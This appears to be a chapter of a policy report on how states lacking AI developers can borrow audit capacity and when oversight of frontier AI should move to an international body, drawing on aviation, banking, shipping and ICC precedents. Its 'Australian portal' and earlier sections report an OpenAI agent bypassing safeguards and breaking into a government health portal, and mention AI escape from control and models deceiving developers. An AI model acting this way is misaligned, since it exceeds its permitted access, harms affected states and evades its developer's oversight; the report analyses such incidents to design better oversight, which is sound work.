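A new institute wouldn't have to pay for everything the first ones did. In IFP's budget for a full centre, developing tests and standards costs $24.6 million, while running the tests and following the field costs $13.7 million. UK AISI publishes many of its testing tools for anyone to use. A small state could start with those tools and spend its money on people who know how to run them.

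### Why a state without developers needs audits

In September 2026 it emerged that an OpenAI model had bypassed its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Australia could not have prevented this by testing products on sale in the country, because OpenAI was still training the model. Only someone with access to the developer could have found the weakness beforehand, and Australia had no legal power over OpenAI's training.

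A state can also become a host at short notice. Developers look for cheap electricity, land and fast permits, and can build a data centre in less time than a government needs to write a law, set up a regulator and train inspectors. If the government starts this work only when the site opens, the first training run may finish before anyone can check it, and the company may have chosen the country for that reason.

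Other states have to trust findings they cannot check, and sometimes no findings are published. After the White House stopped the American centre's public reports in June 2026, US Senator Budd had to write to two senior officials about what he had learned from press reports, as his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026) shows. ABC News reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) that in November the centre still wasn't publishing its research and had no permanent leader. A health ministry in Ghana would be even less likely than an American senator to get a full answer.

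### Five ways to borrow capacity

Governments have found several ways to meet duties they lack the staff to perform. These arrangements differ most in who is responsible for mistakes.

| Arrangement | Who examines | Who is legally responsible | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| International monitoring on request | International inspectors | The state that asks | Nuclear inspections |
| Transfer of duties | Another state | The state that takes on the duties | Leased aircraft |
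| Regional pooling | A shared inspectorate | Each member state | Regional aviation safety bodies |
| Reliance | A trusted foreign regulator | The state that relies on it | Medicines |
| Authorised private inspectors | Private firms | The state that authorises them | Ship classification |

### International monitoring on request

Trager and colleagues propose that their International AI Organization examine a firm directly if the state with jurisdiction over it asks. Inspectors then check whether the firm meets the standard and report to that state, which imposes any penalty. The state gets its certificate only if it has a credible way to act on the reports in time. For example, its law could require the ministry to order a correction within 30 days of a finding.

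Such a state would avoid the cost of building a technical agency, updating it whenever the standard changed, and protecting the data it collected. Trager and colleagues add that the service could help a state enter the international market sooner, or protect sensitive data that its own computer security could not. Foreigners may also find an outside inspection more convincing than the state's own. Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared his inspectors to a company that checks lifts. If the building's owner had done the inspection, he said, "maybe there wouldn't be the same credibility".

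The IAEA also shows how this arrangement can fail. Its inspectors visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites for years, but the secret ones were discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then began to consider intelligence from member states, while keeping its own ability to check it. AI inspectors who visited only the data centres on a government's list could also miss secret ones, so they would need independent information about chips and electricity use.

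Few states without a capable regulator have a frontier developer for the service's inspectors to visit, a gap that Trager and colleagues do not emphasise. The plan would help a country that hosted a data centre or a small developer, but Kenya, for example, could not use it to have an American company inspected. Trager and colleagues do mention that states could make international monitoring of firms a condition of trade, but expect this to be controversial because importing states would be applying their laws abroad. It would give affected states some influence over foreign developers. It would be easier to let any state where people use a model request black-box tests of it.

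### Handing the duty to another state

Aviation has a legal procedure for a state that is badly placed to supervise an aircraft on its register. Under Article 83 bis of the Chicago Convention, the treaty that founded ICAO, the state of registration can transfer some of its duties to the state where the airline operating the aircraft has its main office. The two governments sign an agreement that lists the aircraft and the duties, which can include issuing certificates of airworthiness and crew licences. Once they register the agreement with ICAO or notify the other states concerned, states that have ratified the article must recognise the transfer. The state of registration is then no longer responsible for the duties it has transferred.

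An AI treaty could include a similar clause. Suppose a developer has its legal headquarters in Barbados but its engineers and computers in Canada. Barbados could transfer licensing and auditing to Canada, which can visit the staff and already has a testing institute. If Canada missed a serious fault, other states would complain to Canada. Of the five arrangements, only this kind of transfer normally moves legal responsibility, so it gives the examining state the strongest reason to do the work well.

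Transferring audit duties to another state works only while the two states cooperate. Russian airlines once flew hundreds of aircraft on Bermuda's register, and an agreement under Article 83 bis divided their oversight between Bermuda and Russia. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, sanctions left Bermuda unable to confirm that the aircraft were fit to fly, so it suspended their certificates. Russia moved many of the aircraft to its own register, and the airlines kept flying them. An AI agreement would need to state who takes the duties back when relations break down, and whether a training run has to stop in the meantime.

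A transfer can also give the duty to the wrong state. A host state that transferred all its duties to the developer's home state would save money, but it would give up an independent check on a government that wants the developer to succeed. Affected states cannot use the procedure because they have no duties towards the developer to transfer.

### A shared regional inspectorate

Small countries can also employ inspectors together. Six Eastern Caribbean states share one civil aviation authority, which licenses pilots and inspects airlines for all of them. Pacific island states share an aviation safety office whose inspectors visit members that can't keep their own specialists. Each member usually remains responsible to other countries under the Chicago Convention, whoever does the inspecting. Under EU law, member states have since 2018 been able to transfer responsibility itself for certain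 certificates and inspections to the EU's aviation agency.

For AI, the members would first agree on a common standard and a budget. They would then give the shared inspectors legal powers in every member state, so that a Ghanaian engineer could enter a data centre in Senegal. The inspectors would send their findings to the national government, which would decide what to do.

States can save money by sharing an audit capability, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose ten states each need one audit a year, maintaining an audit capability costs 50 million a year, and each audit costs another 2 million. Ten separate capabilities would cost 10 × (50 + 2), or 520 million a year, while a shared one would cost 50 + 10 × 2, or 70 million. Sharing would save 450 million a year, or 45 million per state.

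The members must accept the same methods and priorities, though some would have chosen differently. Pooling is still better unless the loss from this uniformity exceeds 45 million a year per state. A fixed cost of 50 million is realistic for a serious capability, since it lies between IFP's minimal and full budgets for the American centre.

If F is the fixed cost and n is the number of members, each state saves F × (1 − 1/n). When F is 50 million, each state saves 25 million with two members, 40 million with five, 45 million with ten and 47.5 million with twenty. Most of the saving comes from the first few partners, so states don't need a worldwide body to avoid most of the fixed cost. Five neighbours with similar laws and languages may do better than twenty countries that agree on little.

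Members could also spend some of the savings on tests for their own needs. If each of the ten paid 3 million a year for tests in its own languages, the total would rise to 100 million, or 10 million each. That is still far less than the 52 million each would pay alone.

The comparison overstates the savings from pooling, because few of these states would spend 52 million on their own audits and most would spend nothing. A finance minister would have to decide whether a share of 7 million buys enough safety compared with no audit. A country that expects to host no data centres might reasonably refuse to pay an equal share, so the members would probably have to set contributions according to income or use.

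The example also assumes that one team can do ten audits. If ten audits required twice the staff and doubled the fixed cost to 100 million, the total would be 120 million and each state would still save 40 million. If all ten states wanted to know about the same model, one audit could serve them all for 52 million.

When countries share inspectors, one failure can affect them all. In 2020 the American aviation regulator decided that the Eastern Caribbean authority did not meet international standards and lowered the rating of all six countries at once. Regional bodies also depend on every member to pay. The Pacific office has received money from the World Bank, and an AI inspectorate for a poor region would probably need similar support. Donors should have no say over particular findings, especially if a donor is a developer's home state.

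### Relying on a trusted regulator

Many countries approve medicines with the help of another authority's work. The World Health Organization (WHO) runs a procedure for products it has already assessed. The manufacturer applies to a national regulator and agrees to let the WHO share its full assessment and inspection reports in confidence. The national regulator checks that the product is the same and considers local conditions, then aims to decide within 90 days. Under the WHO's guidance, a regulator that relies on another's work remains responsible for its own decision.

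A similar procedure for AI would need the developer's consent, or a treaty that made consent unnecessary. The trusted body would send the relying state its report, including the model version and the limits of the tests. National staff would check that local companies used the same version and decide whether hospitals or banks could use it. The relying state would have no audits to offer in return, unlike regulators with comparable skills, who might negotiate mutual recognition.

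Reliance requires the fewest staff of any arrangement for an affected state, because it needs judges but almost no testers. Stein and colleagues estimate that the judges would need 3 to 20 person-months for each model, so a state that followed four important models a year would need between one and seven people. This assumes that they would examine the evidence as thoroughly as the judges in the original audit. A small unit could probably do a less thorough review with fewer people.

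An honest finding from one country can still be wrong for another. In early trials, a rotavirus vaccine, which protects infants against a severe form of diarrhoea, prevented at least 85% of severe cases in Latin America and Europe, but in a later trial in Malawi it prevented only about 50%. The WHO waited for evidence from Africa and Asia before recommending the vaccine worldwide in 2009. The vaccine was well worth using in Malawi, but a ministry that had copied the European figure would have expected too much from it. Similarly, a safeguard that blocks 95% of dangerous requests in English could work less well in a country where most people write in Hausa.

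### Authorised private inspectors

Shipping relies heavily on private inspectors. Classification societies, which began by rating ships for insurers, now also carry out safety surveys for governments. The flag state, where the ship is registered, authorises a society in a written agreement and tells it which rules to apply. The shipowner pays the society, whose surveyors inspect the ship and often issue the certificate in the state's name. Under the main treaty on safety at sea, the flag state must still guarantee that the survey is complete and effective.

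This could work quickly for AI, because testing companies and non-profits already exist. Several states could authorise the same auditor, which would then examine a developer once for all of them. Each state would need only a small office to choose auditors, read their reports and occasionally repeat a test.

A state's legal guarantee of the inspections it delegates may mean little in practice. In December 1999 the *Erika*, a tanker registered in Malta, broke up off Brittany and polluted hundreds of kilometres of coast. Malta was responsible for the survey under the treaty, but an Italian classification society had certified the ship, and the people of Brittany had no influence over Malta's choice of inspector. French courts held the society liable, and France's highest court confirmed the judgment in 2012. An AI agreement could require every authorised auditor to carry insurance and accept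 claims from affected states, so that victims would not have to wait more than a decade to learn who was liable.

Shipowners can move from a strict classification society to a more lenient one. A state with little expertise would struggle to notice a poor audit, because it would have to judge the audit from the auditor's own report. If a group of states assigned auditors to developers and paid them from a common fee, developers couldn't choose the most lenient auditor.

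### Dependence on the states with developers

All five arrangements draw on the same small group of experts, most of whom live in countries with leading AI companies. The British institute currently looks safer to rely on than the American centre, but a company could stop cooperating with it after an embarrassing report.

This objection applies most to relying on one foreign regulator and least to pooling, where the members employ the inspectors themselves. But pooled inspectors still need access from the developer, which may not value ten small markets enough to grant it. Relying on at least two bodies whose governments have different interests is more practical. If the British and Singaporean institutes reached different conclusions about a model, a state relying on both would know to ask more questions, even if it couldn't settle the matter itself.

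A state that relies on another body's audits could ask for a commitment in return. The auditing body would agree to tell every partner when it stops testing a model, changes its method or receives political instructions not to publish. The partners would then at least know that a lack of published findings didn't mean the model was safe.

### Regulators in name only

Borrowed auditing capacity may let a government sell credible-looking registration to companies that want weak oversight. There is a similar risk in shipping, where Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40% of the world's merchant fleet by capacity, although few of the owners live there. A private company in Virginia runs Liberia's registry. An AI developer might likewise register in a country that hires excellent inspectors but never acts on their reports.

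Outsourced regulation can still work well. Ships from Liberia and the Marshall Islands have had good records in European port inspections, partly because detention in a foreign port is expensive for owners and harms the registry's business. The quality of outsourced regulation depends on whether someone outside the country can see the results and penalize a bad regulator. For AI, the inspectors could send each serious finding to the other member states if the government had not acted by a deadline. The government would keep its authority over the company but could not ignore a serious finding and keep it secret.

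Of the five arrangements, this risk is greatest with private inspectors who rely for their fees on the same companies that the government relies on for registrations. Transferring duties to a capable state reduces the risk, because the small state no longer makes the decisions.

### Languages and harms that foreign testers miss

Foreign testers choose what to test to suit their own governments. Kore and Dhawan report that when Britain renamed its AI institute in 2025, it removed bias and freedom of speech from the institute's remit. A country with deep ethnic divisions could rely on accurate British findings and still not learn whether a chatbot treated its minorities fairly, which is what it most needed to know.

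A product can also behave differently from the model it is built on. Kore and Dhawan cite researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, who warn that small changes to a product can alter its behaviour unpredictably. If a Kenyan company adapts an American model to give farming advice in Swahili, a clean report on the original may be a poor guide to how the adapted version behaves.

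The tests that foreigners are most likely to neglect are often the cheapest to run. Stein and colleagues estimate that a set of standard black-box tests takes one to three people about a week. Translating the questions and checking the answers would take longer, but local universities could do much of this without access to the developer's secrets. A small state could therefore afford to run these tests itself if it relied on other bodies' findings about weapons and cyberattacks.

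### Training that never leads to independence

Borrowing audit capacity is easier to defend if it is temporary, and most plans combine it with training. Trager and colleagues want the international organisation they propose to lend experts to new regulators and find other countries willing to help. They point to Kyrgyzstan, where ICAO found serious aviation safety problems in 2016. Experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained local staff on site, and France, Britain and Singapore donated courses. Kyrgyzstan resolved the significant safety concern that ICAO had raised.

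Despite this help, the European Union kept its 2006 ban on Kyrgyz airlines for years after ICAO closed its finding. A country can correct the listed faults and still not convince foreign regulators that its inspectors will find new ones.

Trained staff may also leave. Kore and Dhawan report that several institutes already have trouble attracting and keeping technical staff because companies pay far more. An engineer in Nairobi who learns to test frontier models can probably find a better-paid job at a foreign company, perhaps without moving. Some institutes have tried joint posts with universities, sabbaticals for people from industry and temporary fellowships, which make it easier to recruit experts for a year or two. But a small institute also needs a few people who stay long enough to remember what developers promised previously.

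Training programmes often track attendance. It would be more useful to set a date by which national staff must lead an audit while foreign experts only observe, and another by which those experts check a random sample of the results. If a state repeatedly misses these dates, a permanent regional inspectorate may be more realistic than another course. Few small states will ever need to run white-box tests of frontier models alone, so a programme with that goal would waste money. It would do better to train people to judge other countries' audits and test products in local languages.

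### What the United Nations plans offer

United Nations plans have focused on helping poorer countries use and develop AI. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted China's resolution on AI capacity-building. The same year, an advisory body to the Secretary-General recommended a global fund to pay for capacity-building and a network of training centres that would share experts, data and computing power. In 2025 the Secretary-General proposed raising $1 billion to $3 billion for the fund through voluntary contributions.

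The advisory body's network would also train public officials in AI governance, which could give a ministry staff who understand evaluation reports. But neither the network nor the fund would give a state the right to see an unreleased model, and neither plan includes an inspectorate. The UN's new 40-member scientific panel on AI will summarise existing research but will not test models for governments.

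Kore and Dhawan, citing other analysts, report that the international network of institutes planned to help set up small institutes or regional hubs in Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America, which would be closer to audit capacity. They also relay a warning that members from poorer countries without money and technical skill could become token participants. The network has since narrowed its mandate to the science of measurement, so it may not be the right body to set up these institutes and hubs.

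The proposed UN fund could pay for a regional inspectorate without changing its purpose much. If it raised $1 billion and spent 5% of that on testing each year, the $50 million would be enough to maintain the capability that ten states share in the pooling example. Developers' home states would still have to provide access. They might find it easier to admit a regional team that other governments had trained and vetted than to answer separate requests from every country in the region.

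## When a task moves from the national to the international level

A state can ask an outside body to monitor its developers, but a government that is protecting a national champion has no reason to ask. Even a diligent regulator may be unable to deal with an incident that begins in its country and does damage in another. An agreement on frontier AI therefore needs rules for moving a task to the international level without the state's request and for returning it later. The trigger for moving it can be the size of the activity, a failure by the national regulator or an incident.

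### The size rule in European banking

The European Central Bank (ECB) has shared banking supervision with national authorities since 2014. The law that created the system, reprinted in the ECB's *Legal Framework for Banking Supervision* (2026), gives two main reasons for the change. Coordination between national supervisors had not been enough in the financial crisis, and weak banks and indebted governments had made each other's problems worse. The ECB directly supervises "significant" banks, and national authorities supervise the rest. At the start, the ECB directly supervised 120 banking groups, which held more than 80% of the euro area's banking assets.

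A bank normally counts as significant if it meets any one of these conditions:

- Its assets exceed €30 billion.
- Its assets exceed 20% of its country's GDP, unless they are below €5 billion.
- It is one of the three most significant banks in its country.
- It has asked for or received direct help from the euro area's rescue funds.
- Its national authority considers it important to the domestic economy, and the ECB agrees after its own assessment.

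The ECB can also choose to treat a bank as significant if it has subsidiaries in several participating countries and a large cross-border business. Banco de España's *The banks supervised by the ECB under the SSM* gives the threshold for "large" as 20% of the bank's assets or liabilities.

The GDP condition places banks under ECB supervision that would be unremarkable in a large country. A bank with €12 billion in assets would meet it in a country with a GDP of €50 billion, but probably not in Germany. The national authority in the smaller country might find it hard to be strict with a bank that so much of the economy depends on.

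Transferring a bank to international supervision under a size rule doesn't imply that its national supervisor did a bad job, and it leaves little to dispute. Landeskreditbank, a public development bank in the German state of Baden-Württemberg, went to court to stay under national supervision. Before the General Court (2017), the ECB argued that a bank's risk profile was irrelevant to its classification and that exceptions should be rare. The court dismissed the bank's action, according to the later appeal judgment on Lexploria, a legal database, and the bank lost the appeal too.

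The ECB can also take over supervision of a smaller bank at any time if this is necessary for consistently high standards. It can do so at the national authority's request, or on its own initiative after consulting that authority. Better Regulation's *Article 67 Criteria for an ECB decision* (2014) reproduces the rule that the ECB must first weigh several factors, including whether the national authority has ignored the ECB's instructions. The banking rules therefore take account of a national authority's failures as well as a bank's size.

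A bank moves from national to ECB supervision more easily than it moves back. The ECB can change a bank's status only after a "substantial and non-transitory" change in its circumstances, and a bank that has shrunk normally has to stay below the limits for three consecutive years. Without these rules, a bank with assets near €30 billion could change supervisors every time its assets rose or fell.

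The size rule applies to continuing supervision but not to licences. The ECB decides on licences for banks of every size, and national authorities prepare the cases. National staff also help supervise the largest banks, under the ECB's instructions. This division therefore moves the final decision to the ECB without requiring it to replace every national inspector.

### A size rule for training runs

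An equivalent rule for AI could also use several conditions, because a rule based only on computation would not account for a small state's dependence on a developer. The figures in the table are invented.

| Banking condition | Possible condition for AI | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Assets above €30 billion | The developer plans a run larger than a tenth of the largest one completed so far | The most capable models affect every state |
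| Assets above 20% of GDP | The developer's data centres would use more than 5% of the host state's electricity | The host may depend too much on the developer to refuse it |
| Three most significant banks in each country | The largest developer in each member state | The international body works with every national regulator |
| Large cross-border business | Most of the model's users live outside the home state | The home state can disregard most of the harm |
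| Help from a rescue fund | The home government owns part of the developer | The regulator would be supervising its government's investment |

If the largest completed run used 10^27 FLOP, the first limit would be 10^26. The Canadian company's run in Norway, at 2 × 10^26, would come under international supervision. If the largest run then grew 3.7-fold in a year, the limit would rise to 3.7 × 10^26, and a second run at 2 × 10^26 would stay with the national regulators. The simpler test for known dangers would still apply to it.

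Used alone, the cross-border condition would move far too many developers to the international level, because almost every popular model has most of its users abroad. The electricity condition would matter more for host states, where a single foreign developer might be the largest industrial user of electricity.

The rule should apply to developers rather than to individual training runs. A run may finish before an international team has read the files, whereas a bank keeps its assets for years. A developer that announced a run above the limit could come under international supervision at once and stay there until three years after its last such run. The evidence would come from its licence application, checked against chip sales and electricity use. If there are five to ten frontier companies, as Belfield expects, the international body would supervise far fewer firms than the ECB does.

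The banking rules for countries outside the euro are a closer model for a treaty than the rules for euro members. Such a country can join through "close cooperation". The ECB then instructs the national authority, which acts on the bank. The ECB must normally allow at least 48 hours for compliance, but can demand faster action to prevent irreparable damage. If the authority disobeys, the ECB can issue a warning and suspend the cooperation 15 days later. The country can ask to leave after three years. An AI body could use the same procedure without any power to enter a developer's building, but a country could also leave to escape a single unwelcome instruction.

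### Unwilling or unable

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for crimes such as genocide and war crimes. Under Article 17 of its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, it must leave a case to a state that is investigating or prosecuting it, unless the state is "unwilling or unable genuinely" to do so.

Under the treaty, a state is unwilling if it is shielding the suspect. It is also unwilling if it delays without justification or its proceedings lack independence, but only when the delay or lack of independence is inconsistent with an intent to bring the suspect to justice. A state is unable if its justice system has collapsed or is unavailable, and it therefore cannot get hold of the suspect or the evidence, or otherwise carry out the proceedings.

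The ICC's judges first ask whether the state is acting on the case. If it isn't, they can take the case without deciding whether the state is unwilling or unable to act. The prosecutor normally has to notify states before a full investigation, and a state then has a month to say that it is dealing with the matter. A prosecutor who defers to the state can review that decision after six months, or earlier if circumstances change significantly.

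Judges at the International Criminal Court decide case by case whether a country can try a suspect itself. In 2013 they kept the case against Saif al-Islam Gaddafi, partly because a militia held him and the Libyan government could not obtain his transfer. The same year they let Libya try Abdullah al-Senussi, a former intelligence chief who was in government custody. An international AI body could similarly take over the testing of one model while the national regulator continued with everything else.

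Unwillingness is much harder to prove against a state with working institutions, because a competent bureaucracy can produce a long record of activity whether or not it intends to reach a result. In 2020 the ICC's prosecutor closed an examination of alleged British war crimes in Iraq. She found reason to believe that British soldiers had abused detainees, and British investigators had spent more than ten years on thousands of allegations without sending a single case for prosecution. But she could not conclude that the United Kingdom had shielded the suspects.

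### Evidence against an AI regulator

The table adapts the ICC's grounds to a national AI regulator. Each piece of evidence could have an innocent explanation, and the regulator should have a chance to give it.

| Ground | Evidence | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Inaction | The regulator has no record of examining the model | The developer hid the training run |
| Inability | The regulator cannot obtain the model or has nobody who can judge the results | A specialist has just left and a replacement is coming |
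| Shielding | Officials enforce a rule against foreign developers but not against their own | The cases differ in ways that outsiders cannot see |
| Unjustified delay | The regulator will decide only after the run ends | The first test gave an ambiguous result |
| Lack of independence | Ministers overrule technical staff without giving reasons | Ministers counted benefits that the staff had not considered |

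A national regulator's inability to do a task is the easiest failure to establish, because outsiders can count its staff and read the laws on access. Unwillingness usually has to be inferred from the regulator's decisions, and a reasonable decision can look the same as a biased one. A panel that considered only whether it agreed with those decisions would become a second licensing authority.

The panel could avoid much of this trouble by first asking, as the ICC does, whether the national body has acted at all. It could check whether the regulator had examined the model, used an agreed test and given written reasons before a deadline. A regulator that had done none of these would lose the task without anyone having to prove its motives.

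A group of affected states, or the international body's own staff, could start the procedure. The home state could have 14 days to answer, half the time the ICC allows, because a training run may last only weeks. Independent experts, none of them from the home state or a state with a rival developer, would then decide whether to transfer the task. A transfer could cover one model for six months. The task would return to the national regulator once the regulator had completed its own audit and the international body had successfully repeated part of it. Withdrawing the regulator's certificate instead would put pressure on the government but would not provide anyone to examine the model in the meantime.

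A powerful state would contest such a finding because it implies bad faith and gives foreigners a reason to demand secret files. The state would also control most of the evidence and could withhold it from outsiders, as the White House did with the American testing centre's reports. A panel could treat missing evidence as a failure, as ICAO's auditors do, but the United States would probably reply that it had to keep the findings secret for national security. One compromise, which would still need the state's consent, is to let a few cleared observers confirm that a test took place and that the regulator acted on it, without copying the results.

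### Criteria for escalating an incident

An incident can require outside help even when the national regulator has done nothing wrong. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs that help. An assessor first checks whether AI helped cause the incident and whether the incident falls in an excluded area, such as military use in some countries.

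Some events go straight to the international level, before anyone has confirmed harm. They include expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of a dangerous model's parameters, and an AI system's escape from its developer's control. Gomez and Machado explain in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* that there is little time to intervene in these cases and that no single party can see the whole chain of events. For example, a developer may know that thieves have copied its model but cannot see what they do with it.

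For other incidents, the assessor asks whether the event belongs to a pattern and grades the harm on a five-level scale. An incident below the harm limit can still qualify if it is spreading across borders or could do irreversible harm abroad. A near miss leads to an alert if it reveals a weakness that matters to other developers or countries. An alert shares information or offers help, while a full escalation mobilises an international response.

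Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten documented incidents. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. One escalation was for a state-sponsored espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code against several countries. An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, led only to an alert, although it contained 1.5 million access tokens. The sample is small, and they acknowledge that other assessors might judge some of the cases differently.

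Gomez and colleagues also found from the tests that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 can miss dangerous events because they often require confirmed harm, and can miss patterns because they assess incidents one at a time. Developers usually see a hazard first but have the least reason to report it. Only someone with data from all the companies involved can see a pattern across them, which is a good reason to collect reports internationally even if states keep every other power.

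The criteria do not settle which institution should decide or what it may do. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers in the United States define in advance which events count as incidents. States could define incidents in a treaty and let the developer, its home regulator or any affected state report one. The international body would coordinate the response until the danger was under control, and its role would lapse after, say, 30 days unless members renewed it.

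### The Australian portal

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then found a way into the Medicare statistics portal of another, Services Australia. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance system. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patients' records.

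Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the following dates, in Australian time, from documents that the government gave to parliament.

| Date | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens non-public files | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing old runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public address at Services Australia | 83 |
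| 11 September | The agency's cybersecurity staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute have been told | 92 |

According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the breach to 18 June, which is consistent with the time difference from the United States. More than half of the 92 days passed before OpenAI recorded the incident, and another 29 passed before it told Australia. The Australian government accounted for the last nine. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay but also wanted to know why government systems had missed the breach.

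Australia had full authority over the portal but almost none over OpenAI, the agent's developer. It could repair the server, question OpenAI's executives if they agreed to appear, and complain to Sam Altman, as Albanese did. No AI law allowed it to demand the training records or order OpenAI to stop using the agent. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent had broken no current law and that the federal police had opened no investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime. Computertrends' Czech report *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* adds that companies could decide whether to disclose such incidents.

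If Australia had already required notice within 72 hours of discovery, the limit in New York's RAISE Act, OpenAI would have had to report by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. Earlier notice would have mattered because criminals could also have exploited the weakness in the portal. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said AI had cut the usual time between the detection of a vulnerability and an attack from about two and a half years to about ten hours.

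The duty to notify would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach, which would have required better monitoring of its agents, perhaps with a penalty for failing to monitor them. A deadline would not have helped much either if the notice still went to an inbox that staff checked once a day. Each member of the World Health Organization keeps a contact point that others can reach at any time, and states in an AI agreement would need to do the same. The affected state should get the technical details immediately, and other states should get only a general warning until the affected state has repaired the fault.

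SB 53 would probably not have helped. It covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer, but reports go to California. Under the criteria of Gomez and colleagues, the breach looks like at least an alert, since it crossed a border and exposed a weakness in how OpenAI controlled its agents. The argument for escalation is stronger if an assessor groups the breach with the July attack on Hugging Face and the agents that probed American government sites, a pattern that no single affected country could have seen in August.

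On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review. One, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), was that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The government also plans a regulator that can evaluate models and impose penalties, and it may create an offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI system. OpenAI and Anthropic have told parliament they would welcome a duty to report.

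These laws could reach any developer that wants Australian customers, but they would be much weaker against a company with none, even though its agents could enter an Australian server just as easily. A parliamentary committee also wanted security agencies to have early access to new models as a condition of training in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). That condition would not apply to models trained abroad.

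### Moving a task too early or too late

If a task moves to the international level too early, the international body may overrule people who understand the case better, or assign its few experts to false alarms. National regulators may also stop reporting problems if they lose control every time they report one. Australia plans to give companies some protection from penalties when they report on time, and states would need similar protection. A report should start the sharing of information, but the regulator should lose a power only after a separate decision.

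If the task moves too late, it may no longer be possible to contain the danger. The Future Society (2026), in its report on a 2025 roundtable in Athens, concluded that incidents come to light too late and that response capacity exists in plans but not in practice. It also found disagreement about whether to act as a precaution or only after an incident.

The amount of evidence needed depends on how easily the measure can be reversed. Engineers regularly save copies of a model during training, so they can usually stop a run and continue later from the last copy, but nobody can recall stolen parameters. A short suspension therefore needs much less evidence than a permanent transfer of the regulator's powers.

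In a hypothetical case, a five-day suspension costs $100 million and continuing the run could cause $10 billion in harm. If suspension would prevent the harm, it is worthwhile when the chance of harm is above 1% ($100 million divided by $10 billion). At that threshold, suspensions would break even with 99 false alarms in every 100.

If 80% of the harm would fall abroad, a home state that counted only its own losses would weigh $2 billion in potential harm and suspend the run only if the chance of harm were above 5%. At a 3% chance, the home state would refuse to suspend the run even though the world would gain from the suspension. An international power to suspend is useful mainly in such cases, because above 5% the home state has its own reason to act.

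### Who may suspend a training run

The developer can act fastest. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that its staff can now stop training if a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. But staff have to notice the problem, and their employer loses money when they act. The host state can order the data centre to stop or cut off its power. The home state can order the company's managers to stop work at every site, but an affected state such as Australia can do none of these things.

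Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) recommends that AI safety institutes get formal mandates to respond to crises, and that governments define in advance what would trigger their emergency powers. It also warns that improvising everything during a crisis would probably take too long, and suggests preparing agreements that states can adopt quickly. An agreement covering training runs would have to name the officials who can give an emergency order and the people who must carry it out.

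One workable rule would let the home state, the host state or the international body order a run suspended for up to 72 hours. Affected states could request a suspension. The international body would send its order to the host state, which would have a few hours to enforce it, much as the ECB acts through national authorities outside the euro area. To continue the suspension for up to 30 days, the international body would need the approval of an independent panel that had seen the evidence. Only the authority that licensed the run could stop it permanently.

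The host state might still refuse, and the international body would then depend on other states to withhold chips or close their markets. Those penalties take months to work, so they would be better at deterring a refusal than at stopping a training run already in progress.

A rival government could try to use a suspension order to delay a competitor. Written reasons, a limit on repeated orders and compensation for unjustified suspensions would make that harder. The time limit also protects the home state, because the order ends and the national regulator regains control unless the panel votes to extend it.

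## Who controls the international body and whether leading states would accept it

Governments will have to appoint the members of a panel that can extend the suspension of an American training run. Those governments will probably also influence the international body's standards, budget and choice of inspectors. States will therefore study its voting rules before they give it any power over their companies.

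### UN agency, independent organisation or club

A United Nations agency for AI could admit almost every state, as the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) does, and so claim to represent the people who bear the risks of AI as well as the countries that develop it. But Trager and colleagues are unsure whether an AI organisation belongs in the UN, because the major powers' interests diverge more on AI than on aviation or nuclear energy. The UN also tends to work by consensus, and Chatham House, a British policy institute, warns that this could limit an AI agreement to the few terms that every state accepts.

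An independent organisation can usually act faster. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a private non-profit formed without a treaty, manages the internet's domain names. Trager and colleagues consider it effective, though states that want more influence complain that it lacks legitimate oversight. A US agency originally appointed ICANN's board. Kerry and colleagues write that the board became accountable to the internet's "stakeholders" after the United States cut its ties. They add that AI raises far broader questions of public policy than domain names do, so governments would need a larger role.

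Companies can also share the board with governments, as they do at Gavi, an alliance that supplies vaccines to poorer countries. For AI, this would bring in technical knowledge but let developers help run the body that audits them. The Forest Stewardship Council limits companies' influence by giving its environmental, social and economic members equal voting power in three separate chambers. An AI organisation could copy this for technical standards, but few governments would let companies and charities outvote them on national security.

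A club of states is the quickest kind of body to set up because the founders choose one another. The G7 countries created the FATF, the anti-money-laundering body, in 1989 with 16 members. In 2000 it published a list of 15 countries and territories it considered uncooperative, none of which had a vote in it. Two of them, Russia and Israel, later became members. A club can therefore admit outsiders over time, but until it does, they face penalties under rules they did not help write.

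### Votes and reserved seats

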